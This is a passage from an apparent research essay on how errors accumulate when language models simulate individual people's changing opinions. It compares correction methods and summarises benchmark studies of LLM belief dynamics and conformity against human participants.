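In simulated idealization, the real person serves as the expert. Suppose a model predicts that people who have learned eight facts about the health program will rate it at 72. Researchers can teach real people the eight facts and ask for their ratings. If their average rating is 60, the researchers can restart the simulation from 60, which removes the accumulated error. At $L = 1$ and $b = 2$, doing this every five steps keeps the error at or below 10 points.

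The researchers can also do something closer to DAgger. Some people who have learned the eight facts will rate the program at about 72. The researchers can give these people the ninth fact and train the model on their responses. This improves the model's predictions in the situations that its own errors lead to. These people aren't a random sample, though, and may like the program for reasons the simulated woman doesn't share.

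Both remedies need real people who have learned as much as the simulated person has. In a racing game, researchers can put the expert anywhere on the track, but they can't find anyone who has learned everything relevant about the health program, so nobody knows what the model should have predicted for such a person. If the last check with real people comes after a week of study and a hundred facts, errors from later steps accumulate uncorrected. A stronger language model could replace the expert, but researchers couldn't check its answers either.

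### Many-round simulations compared with people

The benchmark by Chuang and colleagues gives fairly direct evidence that errors build up in practice. They first had the model continue discussions from what the real participants had written so far. They then simulated the same discussions with the model continuing mostly from its own messages. Within three short conversations, errors were consistently larger in the second case, even for models that the researchers had fine-tuned on human discussions.

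One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that mainstream news organizations are biased and do a bad job. The original Llama model, simulating this person, wrote of "a change of heart" and moved from the lowest of six levels of agreement to the highest, while the fine-tuned version stayed at the lowest.

Chuang and colleagues traced the excessive agreement in their simulations partly to how the models responded to their discussion partners. People tended to move somewhat toward their partner's position, and the original model moved too far in the same direction. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group of four fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 in the simulation. If groups started with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, people kept about 93 percent of their differences and the simulated participants only 77 percent. People's opinions seem to depend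 on their earlier ones more strongly than the model's do. These figures are only a rough guide to $L$, because the people in a group influenced one another and did not all read the same messages.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 openly available models with 341 people. Over three rounds, participants rated the truth of a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow in the next round. The models received each person's demographics and personality results, but had to supply the first rating themselves.

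The models simulated people's first ratings poorly. On a scale from 0 to 4, people's average first rating was about 2.3, while the models' averages ranged from 0.9 to 3.1. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the people it was simulating. Models that reason before answering tended to give lower ratings than people did, possibly because two thirds of the statements were false and these models detected that. If a model corrects a person's mistakes before the simulation begins, it skips part of the idealization it is supposed to predict.

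The models also revised their ratings more than people did, and there was little relation between which ratings they revised and which ones the real participants revised. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how much a person changed their rating and the gap between their initial rating and the average they saw. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight. Larger models were not reliably better.

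Proma and colleagues simulated each round separately, partly to keep the prompts short and partly to prevent "cascading of errors". Because the simulation returns to the real experiment's material every round, their results describe the new error at each round, not how errors accumulate across rounds.

Other comparisons are more favorable. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes OpinioNet, a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which language models represent ideological communities that respond to outside events and to one another. OpinioNet followed real opinion trends on social media more closely than three classical equations did, including the Friedkin–Johnsen model. But it tracks whole communities, so this is weak evidence that a simulation can follow one person.

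Three rounds are also too few to show which kind of growth to expect. If each round adds a new error of 2 points, the total after three rounds is 4.9 points at $L = 0.8$, 6 at $L = 1$ and 7.3 at $L = 1.2$. A study would have to be very precise to tell these apart, even though after ten rounds the errors reach 9, 20 and 52 points.
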